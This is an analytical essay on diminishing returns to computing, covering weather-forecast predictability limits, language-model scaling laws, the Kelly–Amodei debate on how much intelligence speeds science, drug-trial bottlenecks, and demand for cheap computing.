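A weather forecast starts from measurements that are slightly wrong, and the errors grow. If errors double every T days, making the initial errors ten times smaller extends the forecast by 3.3 × T days. Zhang and Emanuel (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, estimated from high-resolution models that useful forecasts now reach about 10 days, and that making the initial errors ten times smaller would extend them by up to five days. A five-day gain corresponds to errors doubling about every day and a half. Two other researchers questioned the experiments, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) responds to them.

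The next tenfold improvement would add less, because errors in small features grow faster. An error in a single cloud spreads to the surrounding storm, then to the region. In a standard theory of turbulence, each stage takes about 0.63 times as long as the next larger one. The total is 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, or 2.7 times the longest stage, however small the original error was. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it implies a limit on forecasting that no computer could remove. A faster computer also doesn't reduce measurement errors by itself, although it can help forecasters make better use of the measurements.

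Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts from GraphCast, a machine-learning model, matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. Errors at ten days fell 86%, and in a smaller set of runs some skill lasted 33 days. But the method works only when the outcome is already known. When they put the same starting conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, errors fell by at most 21%, so much of the adjustment apparently corrected GraphCast's faults.

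GraphCast may also be the wrong tool for finding the limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports no butterfly effect in the usual AI weather models and attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast features. A model trained without those features can't show how much they limit forecasts of the real atmosphere.

Their results also suggest that finer data, which capture smaller scales, can make a learned forecast worse a week ahead. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version stayed useful for only 2.0. Part of this gap may arise because the one-hour version runs 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to build up. However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a simplified mathematical system. A network trained on complete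 data behaved more like the true system but forecast its large-scale behaviour about seven times less accurately.

### AI models and the power law

Language models have no such wall, but their gains do shrink. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of several hundred training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The 1.69 is the lowest loss any model could reach, because part of language is unpredictable.

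| Training run | FLOP | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 6 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 14% |
| 1,000 times the computing | 6 × 10^26 | 1.78 | 17% |
| A million times the computing | 6 × 10^29 | 1.72 | 18% |
| The floor | unlimited | 1.69 | 18.5% |

The first thousandfold increase in computing cuts the avoidable part of the loss from 0.25 to 0.09, and the second cuts it by about a third as much. The exact values are uncertain. A 2024 reanalysis of the same experiments put the unavoidable part at 1.82.

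Developers have already taken the small step from 14% to 17%. Grok 4's training run was about 1,000 times larger than Chinchilla's, and the models of its generation can do many jobs that Chinchilla could not. Some of that improvement comes from better methods, but a small fall in loss can evidently go with a large gain in usefulness, because the last few percent of prediction include things like getting a proof right. Nobody has a formula for converting loss into the value of the work a model can do.

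### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

If the machine produced an AI far more intelligent than any person, Kelly would expect "not much" to happen the day after people recognised it. His essay *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008) imagines that recognition coming on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He was replying to a scenario in which the AI solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email and has working nanotechnology within days.

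Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can find out how a cell ages by reading everything published about cells, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to do experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than life, but people would still have to check them against real cells, which change at their normal speed. He accepts that AI would speed up science and produce questions no human would think of.

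Kelly has since repeated the point in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, where he lists data, experience and creativity as things besides intelligence that solve problems, although most people would count creativity as part of intelligence. In 2017 he also listed five assumptions that he says have no evidence behind them, including that superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

One part of the scenario has since come true. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins well, which biologists had failed to do by calculation for half a century. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Kelly would expect the experiments to come first, but his essay gives little reason to expect that computing would then replace a great many later ones, as it did.

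### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), agrees with much of this. He rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world in days and the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add little. Borrowing a concept from economics, he argues that a field can run out of something else it needs, and more intelligence then doesn't help, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaotic or very complex systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

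Unlike Kelly, he expects intelligence to find ways round most of these limits over time. An AI biologist could invent a test on cells that replaces one on animals, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and he thinks many of these discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a way of editing genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

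The CRISPR example is good evidence that scientists overlook things, but weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up, because people looking back easily spot discoveries that could have been made earlier and forget those that had to wait for an instrument. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI. A commenter in the forum thread *dario amodei machines of loving grace* makes the opposite objection, that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei says in a footnote quoted there that AI will probably improve itself further, but that decreasing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine.

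Economists can express this disagreement as one number, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose research needs equal shares of thinking and experiments, and thinking becomes 1,000 times more plentiful while experiments stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold |

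With an elasticity of 0.5, the model is identical to Amdahl's law with half the work sequential. Kelly's view matches some recent models of AI and the economy, which treat intelligence and physical work as complements, with an elasticity below one, so the gains level off however fast AI grows. Amodei's tenfold speed-up would fit an elasticity somewhat below one that rises as AI invents better experiments.

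This number is hard to measure. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it for AI research, using data on four leading AI companies to measure how easily thinking can replace the computing used for experiments. In one version of their model, thinking replaces computing easily. In another, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter, it hardly replaces computing at all. The data don't yet show whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips, and nobody has comparable data for biology.

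### Drug trials as a test

Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years. Suppose it takes five years to find a candidate and test it in the laboratory, and seven more to test it on people and get it approved. If computing made the first stage 1,000 times faster, the whole process would still take about seven years, so it would be only 1.7 times faster. Cutting the second stage to one year as well would reduce the total to about one year, so shortening trials and approval would save far more time than further computing.

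Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, by Amodei's count, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. He thinks two months would have been enough. The vaccines were also unusually easy to test, because the virus was spreading so widely that trials soon had enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated participants.

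Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The statistics support him. To detect a difference reliably, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 16 ÷ (effect size)²

where effect size is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while one with an effect of 1 needs only 16. AI that designed much better drugs would therefore make trials smaller and cheaper. It would not always make them shorter. If a drug is supposed to prevent dementia for ten years, somebody has to wait ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that predicts the outcome. Amodei says the same about drugs against ageing.

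Choosing better drugs to test could help more than testing them faster. Around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. An AI that could tell which ones would fail might produce several times as many successes from the same number of trials, and at most ten times as many, without shortening any of them. On drugs, Kelly seems right about the day after and probably about the year after, while Amodei's decade is possible but depends on trials changing as well as on AI. The success rate in human trials is the most useful number to track because it would rise years before life expectancy visibly changed.

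### Would people use all of it?

Much of the machine's capacity would go to ordinary uses, and demand for those depends on price. Economists use price elasticity to measure how much more people buy when the price falls. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles use and leaves total spending unchanged. With an elasticity above 1, total spending rises as the price falls.

The economist Gregory Chow studied American computer rentals from 1954 to 1965 and estimated a price elasticity of about 1.4. At that elasticity, cutting the price to a thousandth would multiply use by about 16,000 and spending by about 16. In late 2025, Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated short-run elasticities for language models just above 1, which would leave spending nearly flat as prices fell.

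Actual spending has grown much faster. Between 2023 and 2025, computing per dollar rose 2.3-fold while spending on AI chips rose fivefold. Most of the increase in spending probably came from better models and eager investors and would have happened without cheaper chips, so the elasticity of nearly 3 implied by these figures is probably too high. The price of a given level of AI ability has also been falling 13-fold a year, but customers have not kept the savings. They seem to switch to better models, which use more tokens for each task.

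The elasticity needed to keep the machine fully used is lower than any of these estimates. If computing per dollar grows 37% a year, it rises 1,900-fold by 2050. A machine matching all human brains would have 530 times the computing power of the AI chips sold by late 2025, and demand would grow that much with an elasticity of 0.83. At 49% annual growth, an elasticity of 0.66 would be enough. Applying a short-run estimate to a price change this large is a big leap, but demand would have to become much less responsive to price than it has been for the machine to sit idle.

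Past forecasters often guessed too low, but no one has found evidence for the most famous example, that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said there was a world market for about five computers. The story may come from his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine on a sales trip and got 18. Bill Gates denies saying that 640 kilobytes of memory should be enough for anyone, and no one has found a source for the quote. Ken Olsen, the founder of the computer maker DEC, did say in 1977 that there was no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, but later explained he meant a computer that ran the house.

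Better evidence comes from people who built early computers. In 1952 Howard Aiken recalled that people had once thought half a dozen large machines in research laboratories would meet all the needs of the United States. The British mathematician Douglas Hartree reportedly thought that three would be enough for Britain. These estimates covered the calculations that scientists already did by hand, not later uses such as sending photographs or playing games. Kelly (2010), in *A New Kind of Mind*, similarly predicted that we would use cheap AI "by wasting it on seemingly silly things", as we did with earlier sources of power.

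These stories are a biased sample, because people enjoy repeating guesses that turned out too low. Guesses can also be too high. In the late 1990s, telephone companies laid fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was doubling about once a year, and most of the fibre went unused for years. Demand eventually caught up, but too late for many of the companies.

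### When computing isn't worth its electricity

Thompson and colleagues are less optimistic. If steady gains need exponentially more computing, and computing stops getting cheaper, each gain will cost ten times as much as the last and people will stop paying. In their weather data, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of temperature forecasts. The error three days ahead was 3.0 degrees in 2017, so a thousandfold increase would reduce it by about one degree, or a third.

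This argument is right about a world where prices stop falling, but it doesn't imply that use levels off while they fall. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing is worth b dollars a year. One more unit of computing is then worth b ÷ (2.3 × computing), and a sensible buyer keeps buying until that equals the price of a unit. So

price × computing = b ÷ 2.3

If a third of a degree is worth $1 billion a year, the weather service should spend about $430 million a year on computing whatever the price, so it should buy 1,000 times as much when the price falls a thousandfold. Returns of this kind give a demand elasticity of exactly 1, which would easily be enough to use the machine's full capacity. Demand would run out only if returns shrank faster than this, as they do when a forecast reaches the limit set by chaos.

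Running the machine makes sense only if its work is worth at least as much as the electricity it uses. With today's chips it would draw about 10 terawatts, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $9 trillion a year, or 7% of world output. Much of what people might do with it would not be worth that. At the CMOS limit it would draw about 60 gigawatts and cost $53 billion a year. One H100's worth of computing would then use less than two cents of electricity a day, and by the earlier estimate it could run six AI workers. If those workers could do anything useful, they would almost certainly earn two cents a day. The pessimistic view is therefore strong if efficiency stalls near its present level, but it weakens as chips approach the limit.

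If returns fell that far, several kinds of data would show it. Total spending on computing would shrink for years even as its price kept dropping. Rents for AI chips would fall towards the cost of the electricity they use, and owners would switch off chips that still worked. Customers would keep choosing small models even when large ones cost only a little more. So far the data suggest the opposite, as chip rents are up about 30% in 2026 and demand for tokens is growing faster than supply. But investors are paying for much of this, so customers' spending on AI from their own income would be a more reliable sign than AI companies' spending on chips.
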